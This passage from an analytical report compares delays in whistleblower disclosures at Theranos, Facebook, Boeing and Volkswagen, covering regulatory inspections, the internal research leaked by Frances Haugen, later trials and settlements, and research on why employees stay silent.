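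The Journal's article of 15 October exposed Theranos publicly. By then the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had also begun an inspection, in which the insiders' role is clearer. CMS called it a "recertification and complaint survey". An inspection was due around the end of 2015 anyway, because laboratory certificates last two years and the previous visit was in December 2013. Cheung's letter probably brought the inspection forward by only a few months, but it directed the inspectors to the Edison, which the previous inspectors had apparently never seen.

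The inspectors found that the machine had no written quality-control procedure until 15 May 2014, about eight months after the launch. Theranos replied that it had run checks before then, but it couldn't explain how it had decided how many to run or what counted as a failure. In one case, the laboratory began using a hormone test on patients in July 2014, but its director didn't approve the report validating the test until September 2015.

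On 25 January 2016 the agency notified Theranos of "immediate jeopardy", its most serious type of finding. The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) explains that the term covers violations that have caused, or are likely to cause, serious injury or death. The finding came from a part of the laboratory that the insiders had not complained about. According to Dark Daily (2016), it concerned blood tests that included prothrombin time, a measure of how fast blood clots. Doctors use this measure to set doses of blood-thinning drugs, which can cause bleeding if the dose is too high and fail to prevent a stroke if it is too low.

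Theranos ran the clotting test on a Siemens machine. The laboratory calculates each result by comparing the patient's clotting time with the average for healthy people, which it must determine again for each new batch of the chemical that starts the clotting. If that average is wrong, every patient's result is wrong in the same direction. Theranos had no record of calculating the average for a batch it began using in March 2015. Over six months, 81 patients received results without adequate quality control, according to *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016). The company said it took remedial action on 25 September but issued no corrected reports until 10 November.

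Theranos pointed out at the time that CMS had not found proficiency-test cheating or deleted quality-control data. So the specific violation Shultz reported in 2014 did not cause the company's collapse. Inspectors who came because of one problem found others, and they might well have done the same if they had come eighteen months earlier.

In March 2016 CMS rejected the company's plan to correct the problems and proposed to revoke the laboratory's certificate and impose a fine of $10,000 a day. Theranos then withdrew two years of Edison results, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*. Kingshuk Das, the new laboratory director, was responsible for that decision and later testified that the Edison was "unsuitable for clinical use", Courthouse News reported. The appeals court upheld a finding that the company had not withdrawn the results voluntarily.

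CMS imposed its sanctions on 7 July 2016. According to Theranos's announcement, they included revoking the certificate, which would bar the owners and operators from running any laboratory for at least two years. The company closed its laboratories that autumn. In a later settlement, CMS dropped the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, and Theranos agreed to stay out of laboratory work for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

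The response time therefore depends on which complaint it is measured from. Most finger-prick testing ended 19 months after Shultz's first message to New York, and the sanctions came 28 months after that message. The agency found immediate jeopardy four months after Cheung's letter and imposed the sanctions ten months after the letter.

### Patients and injuries

Theranos's lawyers claimed in 2015 that the company had tested millions of patients. That is hard to reconcile with the figures from Arizona. All but three of the company's 45 blood-drawing centres were in the Phoenix area, and the state attorney general's count, in a 2017 settlement with Theranos, was about 1.5 million tests sold to about 176,000 people in Arizona.

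Nobody has established how many people the wrong results injured. One patient testified that Theranos had reported a positive HIV test, which two further tests contradicted. Another received wrong results about her pregnancy. Maureen Glunz, an estate agent in Arizona, went to a hospital in November 2014 after Theranos reported abnormal glucose, calcium and liver enzymes, and the hospital found nothing wrong. The known cases probably understate the harm, because false alarms usually come to light when someone repeats the test, and nobody has a reason to repeat a test that wrongly shows a normal result. Theranos said that some variation between laboratories was common and that a handful of anecdotes proved little. The anecdotes do not give an error rate, but the failed quality checks suggest that the errors were not flukes.

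### The criminal cases

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients. Another jury convicted Balwani that July on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. The court sentenced Holmes to eleven and a quarter years in prison and Balwani to nearly thirteen, and ordered them to repay investors $452 million. Several former employees testified that they had warned the two executives about the Edison while it was in use. The judge limited how much the defence could question a former laboratory director about jobs held after leaving Theranos.

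The appeals court upheld the convictions, the sentences and the repayment order in February 2025, and in December it refused to rehear the cases. Holmes asked President Trump's administration to commute her sentence, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). In March 2026 the trial judge shortened her sentence by a year under a new rule for first-time offenders who did not personally cause substantial financial hardship, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026). She is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026). The Supreme Court has declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

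### What if the regulator had acted in 2014?

If CMS had handled the complaint it received in April 2014 in the same way and at the same pace as Cheung's letter, it would have found immediate jeopardy in August 2014 and imposed sanctions in February 2015. Most finger-prick testing actually ended in about October 2015. BioSpace reported that the Californian laboratory ran about 890,000 tests a year, and the former senior employee said the Edison ran less than 10% of tests.

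| | Testing stops at the jeopardy finding | Testing stops at the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2014 | February 2015 |
| Months of testing avoided | 14 | 8 |
| All tests in those months | About 1,040,000 | About 590,000 |
| Edison tests, at 10% | About 104,000 | About 59,000 |

These figures are probably too high, because Theranos was still growing in 2014 and the 10% is an upper limit. But they leave out the diluted samples. If patients ordered tests in proportion to the menu, the Edison and diluted tests together made up 37% of the total, or about 380,000 tests in the first case and 220,000 in the second. The share of results wrong enough to mislead a doctor is unknown. If it was one in twenty, earlier action would have spared patients roughly 3,000 to 5,000 misleading results from the Edison alone. Glunz's blood came from a vein, so only closing the whole laboratory would have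 prevented her trip to hospital.

The estimate also assumes that inspectors would have found enough in 2014 to stop the testing. The clotting problem behind the jeopardy finding involved a batch of chemicals from 2015, and without it CMS might have accepted a promise to improve. But an inspector who arrived within a month of receiving Shultz's complaint would have found Theranos testing patients on a machine that had no written quality-control procedure.

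## Facebook Files: what did staff know, and what changed after the leak?

Facebook had no equivalent of the inspectors who caught Theranos. No US agency licensed social networks, and no rule limited how bad an app could make a teenager feel or how angry a news feed could make its readers. So when Frances Haugen left the company in May 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal research, she took them to The Wall Street Journal and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. She argued that Facebook's executives had made statements that contradicted its staff's findings.

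The Journal began publishing the Facebook Files on 13 September 2021. Three of the subjects they covered can be dated fairly well: a programme called XCheck, research on Instagram and teenage girls, and a 2018 change in how Facebook ranked posts. Of the three, only XCheck is plainly a broken promise.

### XCheck and the rules for everyone

Just Security, a law and policy journal, has summarised the eight complaints that Haugen's lawyers filed with the SEC. One contrasts Facebook's claim that it removed rule-breaking content "regardless of who posted it" with its treatment of politicians, celebrities and other prominent users. Facebook put their accounts in a programme called cross-check, or XCheck, which was supposed to give their posts a second review before any removal. According to the complaint, Facebook reviewed less than 10% of that content and exempted many accounts from enforcement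 altogether. One prominent user posted "revenge porn", and the video had 56 million views before Facebook took it down.

A second review is reasonable because moderation at this scale produces many mistakes, and in 2018 Facebook publicly described cross-check as a way to avoid them. But a 2019 internal review, later quoted by the Journal, concluded: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." The reviewers called this a breach of trust. Employees had compared the promise with the practice and written down the result, so there is unusually good documentation of when insiders first knew.

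Facebook told the Journal that criticism of the programme was fair, but that much of the material was out of date and the company had found the problems itself and was fixing them. Facebook had indeed found the problems itself, but it had also had about two years to correct its public statements, and in that time it gave its own watchdog a misleading answer.

That watchdog was the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions. In early 2021 the Board was considering whether Facebook was right to suspend Donald Trump. Facebook didn't mention cross-check when it referred the case. The Board learned of the programme by asking questions and recommended that Facebook explain it to the public. In June the company replied that cross-check applied to only "a small number of decisions".

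Three months later the Journal reported that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. (The figure in the SEC complaint is nearly a million "entities", which may be a different count.) The Board had asked Facebook about the programme before the leak, but learned only from the Journal that the answer was wrong. In October the Board wrote that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and Facebook conceded that its wording could mislead.

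In December 2022, after a longer review, the Board concluded that cross-check served Facebook's business interests more than its stated aims. In March 2023, eighteen months after the Journal's article, Meta (formerly Facebook) accepted most of the Board's recommendations at least in part.

### What the Instagram researchers found

In 2019 and 2020, Instagram's researchers ran focus groups, diary studies and surveys on teenagers' mental health. One 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to Haugen's complaint, 17% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made eating problems worse, and 13% said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the 60 Minutes broadcast in which Haugen revealed her name, gives the last figure as 13.5%. Haugen also said on the programme that Facebook's own research found that girls who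 looked at eating-disorder content became more depressed and then used the app more.

Facebook had never promised that Instagram would make nobody feel worse. The research was an unwelcome finding, not evidence of a breach.

Facebook made the misleading statements later. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told Congress he did not believe the company's platforms harmed children. In August two senators asked for Facebook's internal research on the subject. The company sent a six-page reply without the research and said it knew of no expert consensus on how much screen time was too much.

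The disclosure lag therefore depends on what an employee would have been reporting. Staff had evidence of possible harm by late 2019, nearly two years before the public first read of it on 14 September 2021. But the misleading testimony to Congress came less than six months before that date. For more than a year before the testimony, an employee willing to report only broken promises and false statements would have had little to report about Instagram.

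### How good was Facebook's defence?

Facebook disputed the Instagram story more vigorously than any other. Nick Clegg, its vice-president of global affairs, called the Journal's reporting a mischaracterisation on 18 September, according to *Frances Haugen*, a case history by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. On 30 September Antigone Davis, the head of safety, told a Senate hearing that the company had not hidden its research and that the research did not show that Instagram caused harms such as suicidal thoughts.

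In between, Facebook published two of the slide decks with its own notes, along with a detailed rebuttal. Some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers, and all of it relied on self-reports, which cannot establish cause and effect. The "one in three" figure referred only to teenage girls who already had body image problems. One survey covered twelve problems, and for all of them except body image, girls who had the problem said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

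Facebook is right that the "one in three" refers only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If 45 of every 100 girls in the survey had felt that way, the finding would mean that Instagram made things worse for 15 of them, not 33. Many news reports got this wrong, but they were repeating a headline that Facebook's own researchers had written. The correction is less comforting than it sounds, because a safety team should worry most about girls who already have the problem.

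The point about sample size is weaker, because the 40 teenagers were in focus groups, and a companion survey covered about 2,500 teenagers in the United States and Britain. The Journal also reported that the company surveyed tens of thousands of people in 2021 and matched their answers with records of their activity on Instagram. As for the eleven other problems, an app that comforts most lonely girls may still make some of them lonelier. A designer deciding what to fix needs to know who is getting worse, even though the average matters for deciding whether to ban Instagram.

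The surveys can't show whether Instagram makes girls unhappy. An unhappy girl may spend more time on Instagram because she is unhappy, and may blame the app for feelings that have another source. An experiment can provide better evidence, and in 2020 the company tried one, asking some people to stop using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness than before. Reuters reported this in November 2025 from filings in the lawsuits against Meta. Meta said it had abandoned the study because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, since people who give up an app know they have done so and may expect to feel better. The experiment also concerned Facebook, not Instagram, and Haugen's leak had not brought it to public attention.

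The slides show that many girls who were struggling believed Instagram made things worse, and that the company's researchers took this seriously. The senators needed to see the slides because of these findings, even though the slides don't show how many girls Instagram harmed.

### The 2018 change to the feed

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. For each post a user might see, the software predicted how likely people were to react, share or comment. It gave each kind of response a number of points and put posts with higher totals nearer the top.

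In the version that the Journal described, a "like" was worth one point, a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment thirty. A photograph of a baby with 100 likes would score 100. A post about immigration with 20 likes and ten long comments would score 320, even if all ten comments were insults. (The real system also adjusted for how close the people were to each other.)

Facebook said the change would "put friends and family at the core" of the service. In 2021 it told investors that it had made the change partly to reduce the divisive content people saw. According to Just Security, internal documents described the opposite effect, with outrage and misinformation more likely to spread. In a 2019 report, staff recorded complaints from political parties across Europe that the change had pushed them into more negative messages. One Polish party said its posts had gone from half positive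 and half negative to 80% negative. Staff also projected that dropping the MSI model would cut misinformation by 30% to 50%. In 2020 Facebook removed part of the formula for posts on politics and health, but the Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted a wider change.

Facebook answered that it had changed the ranking to improve people's well-being, and that polarisation in the United States had deeper causes. An experiment around the 2020 US election gives Facebook some support. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for consenting users, and after three months found no detectable change in how polarised those users were. The experiment compared the whole ranking system with no ranking, so it did not test whether a milder formula would have been better. The European parties also had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own negative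 campaigns.

The feed documents therefore mainly record an unwelcome finding, and in 2018 the company may have believed what it said about its aims. The 2021 statement to investors is harder to defend, because by then staff had been reporting for years that the formula rewarded division.

The problem was already partly public. In May 2020 the Journal had quoted a 2018 internal presentation in which staff warned executives that Facebook's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. That article caused a few days of argument. The Haugen documents covered some of the same problems sixteen months later and had a far greater effect.

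| | XCheck | Instagram and teenage girls | Feed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff finding | 2019 | Late 2019 and early 2020 | 2018 and 2019 |
| First substantial publication | 13 September 2021 | 14 September 2021 | May 2020 in part; 15 September 2021 |
| Time from finding to publication | 20 to 32 months | About 18 to 23 months | About two to three years |
| What the documents show | A broken promise, then a misleading answer to the Oversight Board | An unwelcome finding, then misleading statements to Congress | An unwelcome finding, then a misleading statement to investors |

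### Sophie Zhang's earlier disclosure

On 14 September 2020, a year before the Journal's Instagram article, BuzzFeed News published parts of a memo by Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook had just fired. Zhang had worked on finding fake accounts and pages that made politicians look more popular than they were. The memo described governments and parties abusing the platform this way in many countries, including Honduras and Azerbaijan.

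Zhang had reported the Honduran network internally in 2018. Facebook took it down nearly a year later, in July 2019, and by Zhang's account it soon returned. Facebook had failed to enforce its own published rules, which is closer to a broken commitment than most of what Haugen revealed.

Little followed, even after Zhang gave The Guardian a fuller account under her own name in April 2021. Congress did not take it up, and British legislators heard her evidence only in October 2021, after Haugen had made Facebook's conduct front-page news. Haugen's disclosures probably got more attention for several reasons. Few American voters were worried about fake support for the president of Honduras, but many had daughters who used Instagram. Zhang had also written her memo for colleagues, and when it leaked she had no lawyer, complaint or series of articles ready. Haugen revealed her name in a prime-time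 interview timed for two days before a Senate hearing.

### From recruit to witness

Facebook recruited Haugen in 2019. She told CBS News that she took the job only on condition that she could work against misinformation, because she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories. She joined the civic integrity team, which dealt with risks to elections. Facebook dissolved the team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election. The company says it distributed the work to other units. Haugen says she stopped trusting Facebook to spend what safety required when it dissolved the team.

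That same month she met Jeff Horwitz, the Journal reporter who later led the series. If their meeting counts as outside disclosure, it came about a year after the first Instagram findings and nine months before publication.

Haugen spent part of that time copying documents from an internal network. Thousands of her colleagues could have opened many of the same files, but hardly any took them outside the company. She told CBS she wanted to get out enough "that no one can question that this is real". She waited longer than Tyler Shultz, whose first complaint about Theranos concerned a single irregularity, and brought far more evidence. Facebook could dispute what the documents meant, but it never seriously claimed they were false.

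Frances Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. A nonprofit legal group called Whistleblower Aid helped her use the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law under which companies may not stop employees from giving internal documents to the SEC. Her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC in September. Partly because she used this law, the complaints accuse Facebook of misleading investors, even where the people hurt were teenagers. She revealed her name on 3 October and testified to the Senate on 5 October.

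Facebook then questioned Haugen's credentials. According to AIWI, spokespeople said she had worked there for less than two years, had not attended high-level decision-making meetings and was testifying about subjects she had not worked on. If true, these points are a good reason to discount her opinions about executives' motives, but they do much less to discredit the documents. A better objection is that Haugen chose which pages to copy, and someone looking for evidence of harm will collect more of it than a random sample would contain. A Facebook spokesperson called the documents stolen, but the company never sued her.

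### What changed in the first months

On 27 September 2021, thirteen days after the Instagram article, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. This was the leak's quickest result, and the only one that came before the harm it was meant to prevent, since the product did not yet exist. Facebook was also under other pressure, as 44 attorneys general had asked it in May to drop the plan.

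Teenagers already on Instagram waited much longer for stronger default protections. Meta introduced separate accounts for them with these protections in September 2024, three years after the Journal's article.

After the leak, Haugen also testified to the British and European parliaments in the autumn of 2021. AIWI says that her evidence "fed into" the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which require large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. The European Commission had already proposed the first law in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of the second in May 2021, so she can't have prompted either one. She may still have strengthened support for them and influenced some provisions.

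AIWI notes that the two US bills Haugen supported, on access to platforms' data and on children's safety, had still not become law when it wrote its account. Haugen said in 2022 that Meta had made few meaningful changes.

### The complaints to the SEC

No enforcement action from the eight complaints appears to have become public. According to Just Security, the SEC can decide whether to investigate and how long to take, and it usually keeps its reviews confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it rejected a complaint or never examined it.

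The complaint about hate speech shows one difficulty the SEC would have faced. Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook removed about 94% of the hate speech it found. In an internal study, staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech on the platform. These percentages are shares of different totals. Suppose that users post 1,000 hateful messages, Facebook's systems find 50 and the company removes 47. It has removed 94% of the hateful messages it found, but less than 5% of all those posted. A listener would probably get the wrong impression from the 94% figure, but the SEC would have had to prove that the statement was false or misleading and that it mattered to investors.

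### The trials of 2026

Meta lost or settled several large cases in 2026. AIWI notes that more than 40 state attorneys general, hundreds of school districts and dozens of individuals have sued social media companies since Haugen's disclosures. The timing alone doesn't show that she caused the lawsuits, and their origins differ.

One case in New Mexico began with an undercover investigation in which the attorney general's office created accounts for fictional children. The accounts received sexually explicit images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* quotes the judge's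 finding that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state. That finding goes further than anything in the leaked slides. Insiders had not started the case, but they contributed evidence to it. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reports that the jury saw Meta's internal correspondence and heard from whistleblowers who had left the company.

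New Mexico's second case grew out of the older Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the political consulting firm obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. On 25 September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*. Nine of the 26 concerned the company's response to the scandal.

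In a recorded deposition, the state's lawyer also questioned Zuckerberg about the XCheck programme and a "whitelist" that shielded politicians from fact-checks. Zuckerberg replied that he wasn't familiar with such a list, according to Bowling's *New Mexico Department of Justice presents Mark Zuckerberg deposition* (2026). In October, the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or roughly $570 for each of the 43.9 million violations the jury had counted. Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion because, it said, the state had not shown that the statements harmed anyone, ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports. The company plans to appeal, so the final sum may be much smaller.

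Individual users brought thousands of other cases. The first verdict came in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Meta has appealed. It later settled with the two teenagers whose claims were due for trial in late October, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). These plaintiffs mainly challenge design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The companies deny designing their products to addict young people.

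The states' joint case has the clearest link to the leak. The attorneys general began their investigation after the Journal's 2021 reporting on Instagram, according to the Associated Press report *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The states sued in 2023, and the trial opened in California on 18 August 2026.

A later trial against Meta included evidence that Haugen had not supplied. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, led the testimony, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Béjar had gone public in 2023 with separate findings, including a company survey in which about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within the previous week. He had emailed his findings to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021,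 the day Haugen testified before Congress.

Meta settled on 26 August, eight days into the trial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the deal's value at up to $17 billion over ten years. The Associated Press says up to $18 billion, but its figure of about $5.3 billion for 30% of the total implies closer to $17.7 billion. Meta will pay that 30% only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount. The judge quickly approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Even if Meta pays the full sum, the average annual payment over ten years will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

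The new restrictions may matter more to teenagers than the money. For users under 18, Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day, block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows them, hide the number of likes, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The rules on likes and filters directly concern how users compare their looks with other people's, which Instagram's researchers had studied in 2019. Béjar called the settlement a significant milestone but objected that it lets Meta define harm.

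The settlement came four years and eleven months after the Journal's article described the slides, so a girl who was 14 at the time of the article was already too old for the protections.

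## Where did the delay arise in the four cases, and why did people wait?

At Facebook and Theranos, most of the delay came after an insider had told an outsider, while at Volkswagen almost all of it came before. Boeing is harder to classify because its employees knew different parts of the problem at different times, and a second crash grounded the plane before the public could read what insiders had revealed.

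### What did Boeing's staff know?

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled near a stall. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single vane on the fuselage that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the vane was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do so again each time the pilots pulled it back up.

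On 1 November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents until 2018 but never gave it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. No rule specifically required Boeing to share it.

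In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to call MCAS by its name internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system. They worried that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Whether this was already a breach is debatable, because the description was technically accurate and Boeing gave the FAA some documents that called MCAS new.

The evidence from 30 March 2016 is stronger. That morning two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, unaware of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times.

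Seven weeks after the first crash, which happened in October 2018, Boeing assured the FAA that there had been "No process violation or non-compliance" (Gates, *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*). But before the second crash, engineers described flaws in Boeing's safety analysis to The Seattle Times (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*, 2020). The newspaper asked Boeing and the FAA for comment on about 6 March 2019. The second plane crashed on 10 March, the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, and the newspaper published its article on 17 March. The FAA's own hotline did not receive reports from four current or former Boeing employees until 5 April, according to CNN (2019).

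### The dates side by side

Lags are in months. Where a source gives only a year or a season, the table shows the range of possible lags. The last column shows whether the disclosure took effect before, during or after the harm.

| Case | First knowledge | Internal warning | Onset of harm | Outside disclosure | Public exposure, and by whom | Corrective action | Disclosure lag | Response lag | Outcome |
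|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 2.0-litre cars | May 2006 | May and autumn 2006 | 2008 | Aug 2015 | Sept 2015, US regulator | Oct 2015, recall order; Jan 2016, first repairs | 111 | 2 to 5 | During |
| Volkswagen, 3.0-litre cars | By the first sales, about 2008 | None known | About 2008 | None known | Nov 2015, US regulator | 2016, settlement | None | None | During, without an insider |
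| Boeing, MCAS | June 2013 to Mar 2016 | Dec 2015, as a question | May 2017, first passengers; Oct 2018, first crash | Nov 2018 to Mar 2019 | Mar 2019, The Seattle Times | Mar 2019, grounding | 32 to 69 | 0 to 4, but the crash forced the action | After |
| Theranos, 2014 complaint | Autumn 2013 | By Sept 2013 | Autumn 2013 | Mar 2014 | Oct 2015, The Wall Street Journal | Oct 2015, most finger-prick tests end; July 2016, sanctions | About 6 | 19 to 28 | During |
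| Theranos, 2015 letter | Autumn 2013 | By spring 2014 | Autumn 2013 | Sept 2015 | Oct 2015, The Wall Street Journal | July 2016, sanctions | About 24 | 10 | During |
| Facebook, XCheck | 2019 | 2019 | By 2019 | Dec 2020 | Sept 2021, The Wall Street Journal | Mar 2023, partial reform | 12 to 23 | 27 | During |
| Facebook, teenagers on Instagram | Late 2019 | 2019 to 2020 | By 2019 | Dec 2020 | Sept 2021, The Wall Street Journal | Sept 2024, teenage accounts | About 12 | 45 | During |
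| Facebook, Instagram for children | Late 2019, from research on teenagers | 2019 to 2020 | Never launched | Dec 2020 | Sept 2021, The Wall Street Journal | Sept 2021, plan paused | About 12 | 9 | Before |
| Facebook, feed ranking | 2018 | 2018 | Jan 2018 | By May 2020 | May 2020, The Wall Street Journal | 2020, partial change | 17 to 28 | Unclear | During |
| Facebook, Honduran fake accounts | 2018 | 2018 | By 2018 | Sept 2020 | Sept 2020, BuzzFeed News | July 2019, temporary removal | 21 to 32 | Action came first | During |

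Volkswagen's dates are the firmest, although deleted files could have shown that people knew earlier. The starting point for Theranos assumes that staff understood the problem when patient testing began. The delay before disclosure was at most about two months if it is counted instead from the switched proficiency tests of early 2014, which Tyler Shultz complained about.

In the Facebook rows, the disclosure date is December 2020, when Frances Haugen first met with a reporter. Using the publication date instead would make the disclosure lag nine months longer and the response lag nine months shorter. The response to the disclosure about Instagram and teenagers would still have taken three years.

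Boeing's row in the table is the least certain. The Seattle Times did not say exactly when its sources first spoke, and some of them worked for the FAA. The grounding protected future passengers, so it came while the danger continued. But the second crash prompted it before the insiders' account was published, so the table puts the disclosure after the harm.

### Was the longer wait before or after telling an outsider?

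At Volkswagen the disclosure lag was more than twenty times the response lag. Regulators moved quickly because they were already investigating and had the power to block sales. An employee who had approached them in 2007, before anyone had measured the cars' emissions on the road, might have waited much longer for action.

If the European Commission was warned in 2011, as reported, Volkswagen's disclosure lag would fall to between 56 and 67 months and its response lag would rise to between 46 and 57 months. Officials' slow response would then account for almost as much of the delay as employees' silence.

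The 2014 complaint about Theranos took about six months to reach a regulator and at least nineteen months to have any effect. Facebook's XCheck and Instagram cases follow the same pattern. Haugen could give documents to a newspaper and a regulator, but neither could order the company to redesign its product. Facebook paused its unreleased children's app in two weeks but took years to change the app that millions of teenagers already used.

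Boeing's staff had the most time to prevent harm. After the March 2016 redesign, 14 months passed before the first passengers flew on a MAX, and 31 months before the first crash. Volkswagen's engineers also had more than a year between the first warning and the first sales. At Theranos, the breach that affected patients began when the testing did, so staff had almost no time to prevent harm.

### Why did people wait?

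Research on employee silence mostly concerns people who don't tell their bosses about a problem. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging relationships, ten thought speaking would make no difference and nine feared punishment. (Many gave more than one reason.)

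The sample is small, and only eight people mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. Most of the silence was about ordinary matters, such as a colleague's poor work. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger survey of 845 line managers with a similar result. Only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

But in the four companies, some employees did tell their managers. What needs explaining is why so few of them then told an outsider.

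Part of the delay at Theranos arose because Shultz went to Elizabeth Holmes before he wrote to New York state regulators. Reporting to managers first explains very little of the delay at Volkswagen, where a senior manager rejected the engineers' objections within six months and another 105 months passed before an employee told a regulator.

Being overruled may discourage people from trying again. Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness contributes to silence, according to NYU Stern. They ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. The finding fits Volkswagen, where managers approved the defeat device again in 2007 and 2013, but it does not explain Shultz well, since he complained to a regulator despite being a junior employee.

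There is good evidence that **fear of retaliation** contributed to the delay at Boeing. In 2016 a senior engineer who worked for Boeing but acted on the FAA's behalf insisted on stricter tests of the MAX's engine fire-suppression system. His colleagues backed him, and managers eventually agreed to tougher tests. Less than a month after his colleagues backed him, Boeing removed him from the programme, two people told The Seattle Times. The dispute did not concern MCAS, but other engineers could see what had happened to him. They also had weak legal protection. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) explains that until December 2020, federal protections for aviation whistleblowers covered airline employees but not the staff of aircraft manufacturers.

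At Theranos, legal threats probably helped delay Erika Cheung's letter, which she sent 17 months after leaving. Such threats cannot explain when Shultz complained, because the company threatened him only afterwards. At Facebook, fear explains little of the nine months between Haugen's meeting with a reporter and publication. She spent part of that time copying documents.

**When many people know about a breach, each can expect someone else to report it.** In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet said colleagues knew of the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. According to Dark Daily (2022), Shultz told NPR that the technology's failure was an "open secret" at Theranos. Thousands of Facebook employees could have opened the documents that Haugen copied.

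Suppose that 20 people at Volkswagen knew the secret for nine years and that each had a 2% chance per year of telling a regulator. If they decided independently, the probability that none of them would speak is less than 3% (0.98 to the power of 180). Either each person was much less likely to speak than the assumed 2%, or the same pressures kept them all quiet. The second explanation is more plausible, because they answered to the same managers and faced the same risk of prosecution. One more person in the same position would not have made disclosure much more likely.

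**Complicity** as a reason for waiting fits Volkswagen best, because the engineers who understood the software had helped to build it. At Theranos, former employees told Carreyrou that they had obeyed Sunny Balwani's order about the proficiency tests, though they worried that it violated federal rules. Shultz was less complicit. According to KFF Health News, he had worked there for only eight months when he sent Holmes his final complaint. Haugen had not designed the programmes she exposed.

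Stuart Johnson, who had helped get Volkswagen's cars certified, is an exception, though he told the regulator only when it was already close to discovering the cheating. Once exposure looks likely, someone who took part may be safer cooperating than continuing to lie.

Partial knowledge contributed more to the delay at Boeing than in the other three cases. In December 2015 an employee asked whether a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the vane on which MCAS relied, could make the system misbehave. When another employee asked a similar question the following June, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A day later an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activations, which had troubled a test pilot, were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the tail badly out of position, as later happened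 in both crashes.

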